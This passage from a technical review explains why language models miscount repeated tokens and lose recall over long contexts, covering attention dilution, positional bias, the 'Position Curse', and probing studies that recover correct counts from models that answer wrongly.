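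Text-to-speech models, which read text aloud, allow a cleaner comparison. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on sentences such as "The dog was very … big", with one word repeated up to 32 times. Each sentence had a control with the same number of words, in which up to eight different words replaced the repeated one. A speech recognizer transcribed the recordings so the researchers could count the words.

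With six or more repetitions, the models produced the right number 18.2% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the controls. In four of the models, accuracy rose when each word recurred less often, from 10% with a single repeated word to 48% with two alternating words, 74% with a cycle of four and 93% with a cycle of eight. Commas between the repetitions made no difference.

This seems to contradict Dai and Fan, but the tasks differ. A speech model has to reproduce every word in order, which is closer to copying than to reporting a total. Guo and colleagues and Wen and colleagues also found that repetition makes copying harder at a fixed length. Repetition may therefore hurt a model more when it has to keep its place in a run of tokens than when it has to give a total.

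Borodin and colleagues' measurements did not support their expectation that repetition would pull the speech models' states towards a fixed point. A contraction would shrink every difference between states from one repetition to the next, but in the five models they measured, this step stretched some differences at least 21-fold. Repeated text did produce new distinguishable states more slowly, at a median of 0.46 times the rate of the controls. More even attention across the copies was associated with better counting. The states were measured while the models were producing speech, so they don't directly test the theorem about the final state after reading a row.

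Dai and Fan's measurements come closer to such a test. They fitted linear probes, which estimate the count as a linear function of a model's internal states, to the six open-weight models. At lengths the models could handle, the estimate rose by one for each added letter. In rows up to a fifth longer than a model's capacity, the estimate from the earliest layer they examined still rose by 0.32 to 0.51 per letter in five models, and by 0.06 in GPT-OSS 20B. It would not have risen at all if the states had become identical. In most of these models, the early states for neighbouring lengths had moved closer together but were still distinct when the model lost count.

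## Why recall weakens with length and varies with position

Unlike counting, retrieving a fact needs only one token from the context, but it still becomes less reliable as the text grows. Length can reduce reliability because all the tokens in the context share a fixed total of attention. The fact's position can also matter because information from early and late tokens reaches the final state by different routes.

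### How attention spreads out

Attention dilution is the fall in the weight on any one token as more tokens compete for a total of 1. Suppose one token outscores each of the n − 1 others by Δ. Only the differences between scores affect a softmax, so the token's weight is

e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

In the earlier example, a pear outscored three apples by 2 and received a weight of 0.711. Among 299 apples, the same gap would give it 0.024. A larger gap helps, but only up to a point:

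| Tokens (n) | Weight with Δ = 5 | Gap needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 13.8 |

The weight falls almost in inverse proportion to the length n, while the gap needed to offset this grows only with the logarithm of n. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that no trained model can keep widening the gap forever, so no trained model can offset the fall at every length.

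Their proof starts from the finite vocabulary, which confines the starting vectors to a bounded region. MLP blocks are continuous functions, so they map a closed, bounded region to another bounded region. Attention outputs are averages of the values, so they stay within the values' range. The scores in every head therefore stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, however long the text is. If δ is the difference between that minimum and maximum, the earlier limit of e^δ/n applies to every attention weight, so all the weights shrink towards zero as n grows. This result applies to heads that attend to the whole context, but not to a head with a fixed window of recent tokens, because the number of tokens it attends to stops growing.

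The length at which this becomes a problem depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores in two Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across the heads of the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.82 across those of the 7-billion-parameter model. With a spread of 5.82, no token in a context of 4,000 can receive more than about 8% of a head's attention. But the widest spread in the smaller model was 14.78, enough for one token to receive half of a head's attention in a context of 2.6 million tokens. Retrieval may need only a few such heads, so the average is a poor guide to whether a model can find a fact. The measurement also doesn't show whether the heads with the widest spread look for facts or just attend to the start token.

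To observe dilution, the researchers trained a small network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set. Accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items, the largest size used in training, to 89.7% with 128, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, and the attention weights became visibly more even. Dilution is probably not the only cause, because larger sets drawn from the same distribution contain more near-ties for the largest item, which would make the task harder even for a perfectly sharp head.

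They also tried sharpening the weights after training by stretching the scores whenever attention was too spread out. This raised accuracy only from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. On large sets the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and sharpening cannot correct that. The method did better when the model could adapt to it. Gemma 2B improved on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks when they also applied it during fine-tuning.

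### Scaling the scores with length

Since the necessary gap grows with the logarithm of n, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, does this by replacing e^z with n^(sz) in the softmax, where z is the score and s is a number that each head learns. The weight in the example becomes

n^(sΔ) / (n^(sΔ) + n − 1)

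With Δ = 5 and s = 0.43, the top token's weight is 0.995 for 100 tokens and even closer to 1 for 10,000. The top token keeps its weight at any length if sΔ is greater than 1, which here means a gap of more than 1/s, or about 2.3. If all the scores are closer together than that, attention still spreads out.

Nakanishi based the logarithm on an experiment in which a small model learned a separate multiplier for each context length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned values followed a logarithmic curve.

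For the main test, Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens, fine-tuned them to answer questions, and asked them for a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The standard model failed beyond short contexts. A model trained with Scalable-Softmax from the start stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. In an example with 8,000 tokens, none of the standard model's 144 heads put noticeable attention weight on the number. Over 100 trials, models that put more weight on the number usually retrieved it, which supports dilution as part of the problem.

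The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage. Before testing, Nakanishi increased a constant in the rotary encoding 50-fold to help the models read longer texts, and did not retrain them. This change alone hurt the standard model even on short texts, so part of the gap reflects how well each model handled the change. Models switched to Scalable-Softmax after training, or for the last eighth of it, gained only some of the benefit and retrieved far less than the model that had used it throughout.

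Scalable-Softmax does not address position either. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), which proposes a different positional encoding, treats fading attention as a separate problem and suggests combining the two methods. Scalable-Softmax also does not help a head count identical items, because when n copies have equal scores, each still gets a weight of 1/n, whatever the multiplier.

### Recall of rare pairs over long distances

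Ordinary softmax models can recall a single item across many thousands of tokens if they have trained on texts of that length. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (Brösamle, 2026) used them as a baseline for a new type of attention. One test used pairs of adjacent tokens that occurred at most 100 times per 10 billion tokens of training data and appeared at least twice in the same document. Most were parts of names or technical terms. When the first token of a pair appears again, a model that can attend to the earlier occurrence has a good chance of predicting the second token.

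Brösamle measured how well models predicted that second token at different distances, then replaced the earlier occurrences with random tokens to see how much they helped. The largest softmax model predicted very well even at long distances. A similar-sized model that compresses the context into a fixed amount of memory got sharply worse with distance. In the farthest group of pairs, the earlier occurrence only about doubled the probability this second model gave to the right token.

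The softmax model was also almost perfect at finding one number in repetitive filler text of up to 16,000 tokens. It had first trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, then on another billion tokens in sequences of 16,384. Brösamle describes this extra training as crucial. Dilution therefore doesn't prevent a model from recalling one distinctive item at 16,000 tokens, and a failure just beyond the training length may have more to do with training than with the softmax.

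Rare pairs are a favourable case, though. The test excluded pairs whose first token had appeared with a different continuation between the pair's two occurrences, so the correct match had no close competitor, whereas in a row of identical words every copy is one.

### Paths through the causal mask

Dilution alone affects all positions equally, but the causal mask gives early tokens more paths to the final state. In each layer, information can stay at its position or move to any later one. A path is one sequence of these steps that takes a token's information to the last position by the last layer.

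In a three-layer network with five input tokens, information from the fourth token can be at positions 4 and 4, 4 and 5, or 5 and 5 after the first and second layers respectively. It must be at position 5 after the third, so the fourth token has three paths. The first token has 15, while the last has only one, because its information cannot move to another position. For token i out of n in a network with L layers, the number of paths is the binomial coefficient C(n − i + L − 1, L − 1).

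Barbero and colleagues use these paths to limit how much a small change in token i's starting vector can change the final state at position n:

sensitivity(i) ≤ C · Σ a₁(k₁, i) · a₂(k₂, k₁) · … · a_L(n, k_(L−1))

The sum runs over all paths i ≤ k₁ ≤ … ≤ k_(L−1) ≤ n. Each factor a is the attention weight for that step divided by a constant, plus 1 if the information stays at the same position, since the residual stream carries it forward. C depends on the MLP blocks and the normalization steps. When the sum is small, the final state can barely respond to the token, which is called over-squashing.

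To derive the bound, Barbero and colleagues replace layer normalization with constants and treat the attention weights as independent of the input. The second simplification seriously limits how well the bound applies to retrieval, because a head finds a fact by changing its weights to suit the content. The result is also only an upper bound, so a large sum doesn't guarantee that the model uses the token.

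Counting paths also doesn't measure how much information each path carries. The next table shows each token's share of the influence on the final state under the simplest assumption, that every position attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The table gives the shares first for attention alone and then with a residual stream that contributes half of every update.

| Token | Paths | Share, attention only | Share, with residual stream |
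|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.668 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.211 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.083 | 0.144 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.008 | 0.216 |

With attention alone, a token's influence on the output falls steadily from the first token to the last. The residual stream gives the last token a direct route to the output, which makes the curve U-shaped, with its lowest point at the token just before the last.

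This may help explain why Gemini 1.5 had more trouble with a zero at the end of a row of ones than at the start. In the original prompt, the question followed the digits, so the zero came late in the text but lacked the direct route that the last token has. The link is only suggestive because a trained model's attention is far from even.

### Lost in the middle

Experiments showed the U shape before anyone had a theory of it. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which was relevant, and varied that document's position. GPT-3.5 and Claude, then among the leading models, answered best when it was near the start or end and much worse when it was in the middle. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) reviews this history, including a 2024 study in which Hsieh and colleagues found that models' attention was also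 U-shaped, highest at the start and end regardless of relevance. Subtracting the effect of position from the attention made the models better at using the middle of a text.

Explaining both ends of the U took longer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) analyzed how the causal mask and relative positional encodings shape the bias. Its model of attention had no residual stream, and it predicted that the first token would end up with all the influence as layers were added. Real models do not show this. Two papers from 2026 resolved the mismatch by adding the residual stream, as in the last column of the table.

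Chowdhury argues that the U shape exists before any training. With attention alone, a token a fraction x of the way into a long text has influence proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1), where H is the number of layers. A token 1% of the way in therefore has 6.6 times the influence of one in the middle with two layers, and 44 times with three. The residual stream adds a spike in influence at the last token.

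An untrained version of Qwen2 0.5B, with 24 layers and random weights, showed almost exactly the predicted U shape on 2,048 tokens. Switching off rotary encoding made hardly any difference, because random queries and keys have no preferred direction for a rotation to disturb. The U remained after training, and the ratio between the highest and lowest influence rose from about 100 to about 1,000, although the trained model also developed sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents.

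In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each token in a text affected the probability of the predicted next token. They tested ten trained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, including Qwen3 8B. The profiles of influence by position were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at the start and end of the text than in the middle. Their theory predicts these profiles by estimating the balance between attention and the residual stream separately for each layer. The average distance between predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, where 1 is the length of the whole text, compared with 0.62 for predictions based on attention alone. In all 24 comparisons, strengthening or weakening the attention updates shifted influence towards the start or the end of the text as the theory predicted.

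In this account, the mask favours early tokens and the residual stream favours late ones. Positional encodings that give nearby tokens higher scores increase the advantage of late tokens. Chowdhury's result for rotary encoding is compatible with this because it concerns random weights. After training, the effect of the rotations depends on the model's learned queries and keys.

Training data may matter as much as architecture. Barbero and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour recent tokens because these are usually the most useful for predicting the next one. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (Salvatore, Wang and Zhang, 2025) found that training on tasks that require long-range recall gave early items an advantage, training on tasks weighted towards recent items gave late items an advantage, and training on both produced the U-shaped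 curve. Attention sinks contributed to the early advantage, while more complex models showed weaker position effects. Training can therefore deepen or flatten a U that already exists in an untrained network.

These measurements of influence do not measure retrieval. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that influence equals retrieval accuracy. Brösamle's softmax model found numbers at random places in long filler text almost perfectly, though nothing in its design would prevent the U-shaped pattern of influence. A token can have little influence on average and still receive a high weight when it is needed to answer a question.

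### Position effects in recent models

Tests on models from 2025 and 2026 do not consistently show a U-shaped relationship between position and recall. Chroma's copying test showed an advantage for early positions, but Chroma found no effect of position when it hid a single fact in a long text.

Although its results resemble the old pattern, the test in *TimeStampEval* (2025) cannot separate position from difficulty, because it used a different question at each position and one of the answers had strong distractors around it. Of three facts in a long text, models had the most trouble with a funding amount in the middle third, but the text also mentioned another amount, $9.4 billion, eight times. A fact in the first third was moderately hard, and most models always found a ranking at the end.

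*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an early version of a recall test in which a model recalled all the hidden facts 25% of the time when there were four and 85% of the time when there were eight. More facts should not make the task easier, and the researchers discarded the result because the program had placed more of the eight facts near the end of the text. With fixed positions, the model succeeded in all 30 trials, in contexts of up to 28,000 tokens. The discarded result hints that late facts were easier to find, but the corrected test was too easy to reveal a difference. Thirty successes are also compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%.

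Position may affect instructions differently from facts. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) placed a rule at five positions in the files that tell coding assistants how to work, and found no detectable U-shaped effect of position (p = 0.94 for the component that would show one). The paper notes that the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also suggests that instructions might differ from facts because a question gives the model something to match against the text, while a standing rule does not.

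Many recent models do so well on simple retrieval that any remaining U-shaped effect of position is hard to see. These results don't show whether the effect returns when the fact closely resembles the text around it, or when the model must recall several facts correctly.

### The Position Curse

Language models are much worse at retrieving a list item by its position than by its content. *The Position Curse*, published in May 2026, gave models lists of 5, 10 or 20 letters or words and asked for items by position, such as the third from the beginning or the second from the end. Other questions named an item and asked for its position, or defined position relative to another item in the list. Each prompt included three solved examples so that misunderstanding the format would not explain the errors.

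Most of the models counted these lists almost perfectly but were less accurate at locating items in them. The table shows accuracy at finding the item at a given position in lists of 20 items.

| Model | From the beginning | From the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 83.9% | 16.1% |

A random guess would be right 5% of the time. Larger models from other families were nearly perfect when counting from the beginning but still unreliable when counting from the end. Separately, when given the letters X, V, Z and Y, Claude Opus 4.6 got the second-to-last one wrong 27% of the time. When a short piece of code had just two branches, the model usually failed to repeat the second-to-last branch, which was also the first.

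Dilution and over-squashing are not plausible causes of errors in a list of four letters. Difficulty reading the end of the list doesn't fully explain the errors either. In a list of 20, the second item from the end is also the 19th from the beginning, but accuracy depended on which description the question used. On some backward questions, accuracy collapsed in the middle of the list too. Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters tended to give the same few answers whatever position the question asked for.

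The paper speculates that models number the items as they read. Each item's state would then contain its position from the start, and the last item's state would contain the total. Counting and forward questions would be easy because the states would already contain the answers. A backward question would require subtraction. For example, the second item from the end of a list of 20 is number 20 − 2 + 1 = 19. The paper suggests that rotary encoding makes this subtraction difficult because it leaves the value vectors unchanged.

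That last step doesn't fit well with the rest of the explanation. If the states contain the item numbers and the total, the network has what it needs for the subtraction, whichever positional encoding it uses. It may not have learned to subtract them. Results from further training on position questions give some support for this. On a separate test with Python lists, the training raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 17% to 71% for positions counted from the end, and from 93% to 99% for positions counted from the beginning. Written reasoning also helped the larger models, though they still made frequent errors on positions counted from the end.

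## When the count is present inside the network and the answer is wrong

The causes described so far affect how a network gathers information from a long text, but some wrong counts seem to arise later. Researchers have recovered the correct total from a model's internal states on the same prompts that the model answers wrongly. Several of them conclude that the model counts correctly but fails to output the result. If so, sharper attention over the list would not be enough to fix these errors, because they would occur after the model has counted.

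Most of the evidence comes from three methods. A linear probe estimates a quantity, such as the count, as a weighted sum of the entries in a state. The logit lens applies the unembedding to a state from a middle layer, which shows the token the model would output if it stopped at that layer. Ablation switches off part of a network, for example by setting its output to zero, so researchers can see how the answer changes.

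A successful probe shows only that researchers can recover the count from the network's internal states. To find out whether the network uses the count, they have to change those states and check whether the answer changes to match.

### A tally that works

Some text, such as source code and old emails, has lines of a fixed maximum width, and models learn to predict where each line ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Suppose a line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. Adding a space and "tin" brings it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so a line break has to come first. To predict the break, the model has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last one.

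A linear probe recovers this running total after the first layer with an R² of 0.985. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the estimates account for, so a perfect probe would score 1.) Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each total from 1 to 150 and found that the averages follow a twisting curve, which needs about six dimensions, rather than lying along a single direction. They argue that the curve is a compromise, because a separate direction for every total would take up too much room and a straight line would not keep different totals distinct enough.

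Some attention heads then rotate this curve to compare it with a second curve that represents the line width. Each head responds most strongly when a certain number of characters remain. Together, the heads estimate the remaining space, and the model combines this estimate with the length of the next word.

Two interventions show that the model uses this tally. When Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions, predictions became much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the average state for 42 characters with the average for another total changed whether the model broke the line. But the tally is approximate. Probes that chose among the 150 possible totals after the first layer had a typical error of five characters, and the model's features for the total cover wider ranges as the total grows.

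In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) looked for a running count of list items inside Qwen2.5 7B. They copied the model's internal state at one list item into a placeholder in a short prompt that asked for a count. When the list repeated one word, the state from the fourth occurrence produced the answer 4, and the state from the fifth produced 5. The model gave the correct number a probability of at least 0.84 at all nine positions in the longest list tested. The state at each occurrence therefore contains the number of occurrences so far.

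The last copy matters most for the answer. Setting its state to zero lowered the probability of the correct total by 0.95, while zeroing the question's state lowered it by only 0.03. The question came after the list in this test, so the model had formed the count before it read the question.

Hasani and colleagues also moved a count from one list to another. They copied the states of the last few items in one list over those of the first few items in a second list, and the next item in the second list continued from the first list's total. For example, if the first list has six items and the states of its last two replace those of the first two in the second list, the third item in the second list carries a count of 7 instead of 3.

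The tally was much less clear for lists of different items. The probability of the correct number was 0.69 at the fourth item, 0.26 at the sixth and no more than 0.12 from the seventh on. The model also used separators as a shortcut for counting, which fits the large effects separators have on counting capacity.

In these lists, the states for small numbers became distinct in early layers and those for larger numbers only in later ones. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the number of layers limits counting. A model that counted one item per layer would run out of layers, but larger models must add up more than one item in some layers, because the two GPT-OSS models, with 24 and 36 layers, have counting capacities of 36 and 48.

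### Ten apples

The best-known case of a wrong answer despite a count that is readable inside the network comes from Venkatesh, who asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten copies of the word separated by spaces. The Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answered correctly, but the one with 1.5 billion answered 8. The Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters answered 8 and 14, respectively. Each model gave the same answer on every run.

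The correct count was nevertheless easy to recover. In the smaller Llama model, probes at the last position had an R² above 0.99 after every layer. In the larger one, R² stayed above 0.99 through the early and middle layers and fell to 0.93 at the end. In the smaller model's middle and later layers, the probes even estimated the count more accurately for repeated words, which the model miscounted, than for ten different words, which it counted correctly.

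Venkatesh then used the logit lens to find where the wrong number appeared. In the smaller Llama model, the leading number was 12 before layer 14 of 16 and after that layer's attention block, but the layer's MLP block changed it to 8. In the larger model, the MLP block in layer 22 of 28 introduced 14. The number 10 took the lead two layers later, until the MLP block in layer 26 brought 14 back. The small Qwen model settled on its wrong answer at a similar relative depth. Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP block overwrites a correct count with a fixed wrong number.

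The error depends on the form of the list and the wording of the question. The smaller Llama model answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but 10 for ten copies of the digits 0 or 1. In the larger model, separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars restored the correct answer, and the block in layer 26 switched from favouring the wrong number to favouring the right one. Rewording the question also changed the larger model's answer, to 10 with two wordings and to 8 with two others.

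No delimiter helped the smaller Llama model. The paper's results for the small Qwen model conflict, since commas fixed the count in the main comparison but no delimiter did in the later test. Only the larger Llama model's results therefore clearly support the idea that changing the format stops the block from interfering.

The two Qwen models that could count ten apples both gave the wrong number of apples for a list of nine apples and one "banana". The 3-billion-parameter model answered 10 and the 7-billion-parameter model answered 8. In 10 of the smaller model's 36 layers, the banana received two to four times as much attention as an apple, so the model had not simply ignored it. Venkatesh takes this as another case of information that is present but unused. However, extra attention to an unusual word doesn't mean that the model has computed how many apples are left. Overlooking the banana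 also wouldn't explain the larger model's answer of 8, since counting the banana as an apple would give 10.

### Testing the explanation

If a late block overwrites a correct count, removing the block should restore it. Venkatesh tested this on rows of different lengths. In both Llama models, Venkatesh set the block's output to zero. In a separate test on the larger model, Venkatesh replaced the output with the block's average output on lists of different words.

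| Copies | 1B, unchanged | 1B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to zero | 3B, block set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Removing the block never corrected the smaller model's wrong answers. It also lost the model's one right answer, for eight copies, which had been right only because the model usually answered 8. The block influences the answer, since removing it changed some of the numbers, but it wasn't suppressing a correct count. The logit lens supports this. In every row tested from 8 to 15 copies, the leading number was 12 before the block acted and 8 afterwards, so neither number changed with the length of the row.

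The larger model provides stronger evidence. With the average output substituted, its answers were right or off by one at every length tested. Part of this improvement might come from the replacement itself. This model answers 11 for a list of ten different words, and the average output could push other answers in that direction. But the answers still rose with the length of the row, so some information about the count must have reached the output.

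A high R² can also overstate how precisely the count can be estimated. For counts spread evenly from 3 to 15, an R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 0.37, and rounding the estimate usually gives the right count. At an R² of 0.95, the value at layer 26 in the larger Llama model, the typical error is 0.84. If the errors are normally distributed, rounding then gives the right count less than half the time. In the smaller model, the R² was 0.997 at the block in question, and the estimates were good enough for exact counting.

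The probes had only 13 prompts for repeated words, one for each length from 3 to 15. Only the length changed between prompts, so any trace of prompt length would have predicted the count equally well, even if the network had not counted the repeated words.

The logit lens is also open to some doubt. Hasani and colleagues found it too noisy to decode numbers in counting tasks, so they developed their method of copying states. In places, Venkatesh's readings shift between unrelated numbers from one layer to the next. For Qwen, the readings can track only single digits, so they cannot follow the correct answer of 10.

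### Readable counts on wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues ran a larger test with their lists of 3 to 15 items. For each of seven models, they fitted two probes to the last-layer state at the position where the model gives its answer, using 520 lists of common words. One probe estimated the true count and the other estimated the model's own answer. They checked the probes on lists not used for fitting. The table shows how often each model was right, and how often each probe was right on the lists that the model got wrong.

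| Model | Model right | True count, on wrong answers | Model's answer, on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 89% | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39% | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 96% | 76% |

With the counts in the data shuffled, the probe for the true count was right only about 7% of the time. Always guessing the most common count among a model's errors would have been right 11 to 26% of the time. The true count was only slightly harder to read when the model was wrong. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the probe was right in 85% of those cases, compared with 95% when the model was right. How well a model counts therefore has little to do with how readable the count is. OLMo, for example, had the lowest accuracy but one of the most readable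 counts.

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) uses similar pairs of probes on models that count up to nine objects in an image and adds a third probe that predicts whether the answer is wrong.

The contrast is clearest for the lists of 11 items that Qwen 2.5 32B nearly always miscounted, usually as 12. The probe read 11 from 85% of them. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with a 1, it gave a probability of 0.89 to 2 as the next digit and 0.11 to the correct digit, another 1. The logit lens showed the correct digit scoring higher than the 2 in the middle layers and lower late in the network.

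Prompt length could also help these probes. Each word in the sample lists of common words is one Qwen token, so the number of tokens rises with the number of items.

The probe also stopped working outside the lengths used to fit it. When Ait Hou and colleagues fitted it to lists of 3 to 10 items, it estimated about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 items, in all the layers they show. A probe fitted to every length except one was right more than 70% of the time on the missing length when that length was 11, 12, 13 or 14 items. A curved representation like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku would produce this pattern, because a straight line fitted to one part of a curve can miss the rest.

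### A repair for one model

Two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B tend to change an odd total to a nearby even one. Ait Hou and colleagues tried to correct this by multiplying the output of one late MLP block by −0.5, which reverses and halves its effect. They used half of each model's errors to choose the block and the other half to test it.

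The change corrected 20% of the errors in Qwen 32B and 25% in Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. An earlier trial on only eight errors per family had overestimated these rates, at 75% for Qwen 32B and 69% for Gemma. Over the full set of lists, the change corrected 84 of Qwen 32B's answers but made 182 correct ones wrong.

A second method added the difference between the average states for the right and wrong counts. With the best settings, it corrected 28 to 43% of the errors in the three models. In Gemma, however, it reduced accuracy on a sample of previously correct answers from 100% to 35%. These results are evidence against a single faulty block between a good count and the output, because the same parts of the network also help to produce the right answers.

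Training affects which wrong number the model gives. Before it was trained as a chatbot, the base version of Qwen 2.5 32B was already 47 percentage points more accurate on even totals than on odd ones. In the chatbot version, the gap was 77 points. OLMo 2 developed a bias towards a few mid-range numbers during its later training. The researchers looked for a matching excess of those numbers in samples of OLMo's training data and didn't find one.

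### Letters inside words

A similar gap appears when models count the letters in a word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama, Qwen and Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters) with text such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and most models did little better than chance. The base Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1, while the base Llama models gave the three numbers about equally often.

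Probes recovered the letter count at the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Datta and colleagues tested the probes on words that were not used to fit them, so the probes had not simply memorized the words. In Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy for the letters within a single token was over 90% in the early layers, but accuracy stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. Some of the information was therefore lost between the word and the end of the prompt.

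Datta and colleagues attribute the rest of the failure to the last layers. They used the logit lens to track how far the probability of the model's wrong answer exceeded that of the right one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the last MLP block by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last MLP block added 7.5 points, nearly all of the widening.

This measurement includes only prompts the models answered wrongly. On each of these prompts the wrong number must end up ahead, so the gap has to open somewhere, whatever causes the error. To show that the late blocks suppress a correct answer, Datta and colleagues would have to intervene on those blocks and see the correct answer return. They copied states between prompts and found one last-layer head in Qwen2.5 3B that consistently worked against the right answer, but they did not test whether an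 intervention could restore that answer.

The task also differs from counting a row, because the letters are hidden inside tokens and the total never exceeds three.

### Counts and digit scores

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) proposes a geometric reason why a model might encode a count but not report it. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. If the count is encoded along a direction perpendicular to the rows for the digits, changing the count doesn't change any digit's score.

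Garcia asked Qwen3 8B questions such as how many cats appeared in a short passage that also mentioned similar animals. The passages varied in length and in the number of other animals, so the count could not be inferred from length, as it could be for a row of apples. A probe on the state after an early layer, at the end of the prompt, gave the right count 96% of the time after rounding. The model was right 13.7% of the time when restricted to the digits 1 to 9.

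Garcia compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 or −1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the count direction and the rows for number tokens averaged 0.016 in absolute value, hardly more than the 0.013 for a random direction. A direction that predicted the model's next token reached 0.115, so the high number of dimensions doesn't force every cosine to be this close to 0.

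Garcia suggests that training causes this, because most digits in ordinary text appear in dates, numbered lists and other uses unrelated to counting. Extra training of the digit rows on sums left them unchanged, but extra training on counting nearly quadrupled the cosine and raised accuracy to 51.5%.

Two repairs tested the idea. One retrained only the nine digit rows (36,864 parameters). The other trained small additions to the query and value matrices in the attention blocks (7.67 million parameters). The last line of the table shows the result when Garcia used the probe's rounded estimate as the answer.

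| Change to Qwen3 8B | Choosing among nine digits | Writing freely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 7.2% |
| Retrained digit rows | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Retrained attention | 96.0% | 83.1% |
| Probe's estimate as the answer | 98.7% | 96.0% |

Retraining the digit rows left the model unable to answer in free text, so those rows cannot be the whole problem. Part of the difficulty was getting the model to produce a digit at all. When it could choose any token, its first choice was the right digit 0% of the time. Tripling the size of the digit rows raised that rate to 26.5% without any training. Accuracy in free text ranged from 0.1% to 38.8%, depending on how Garcia formatted the prompt and how long the reply could be. Format doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the model chose the right digit only 22% of the time with a chat prompt.

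After its attention was retrained, the model usually gave the right answer, even though the count direction in the early layer was still as close to perpendicular to the digit rows as before. This weakens the geometric explanation, because an early count does not need to line up with the digits if later layers translate it into a form that does. The retraining used counting examples, so it may have improved the count as well as its route to the output. The R² of a probe in the last layer rose from 0.974 to 0.998.

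### Six larger models

The studies of wrong answers described so far probed totals of 15 or less. Dai and Fan tested their six open-weight models, which answered immediately, on rows around the length at which a model loses count. They fitted probes at four points in each network, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through and at the end.

Within each model's capacity, probes could read the count in all four places. After rounding, the best probe gave the exact count 69 to 96% of the time, while the models' first answer token was right 31 to 84% of the time on the same prompts. Probe estimates were exact most often in the early layers, and by the last layer the share of exact estimates had dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points, even in rows that the models could count.

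Past the capacity, no probe read the exact count correctly more than 11% of the time. The models' own answers were also poor, but they were right more often than the probes. As the row grew, the early estimate still rose slowly, but the probe's last-layer estimate fell in all six models.

Dai and Fan's probes were trained only on rows within the model's capacity. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe trained only on lists of up to 10 items also failed on longer lists, but a probe trained on all lengths recovered the count there. An exact count could therefore survive past a model's capacity in a form that Dai and Fan's probes missed. Dai and Fan's interventions offer a separate test.

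In the first experiment, the researchers changed the state at the last position along the direction the probe reads, as if the row had been longer or shorter. This almost never changed the answer, even for counts within the models' capacities. In one case, the edit was more than half as large as the real difference between the states for the two row lengths. When the researchers copied the whole last-layer state from another prompt, the model produced the first token of that prompt's answer in all 20 trials per model. This still happened when they restored the original value along the probe's direction.

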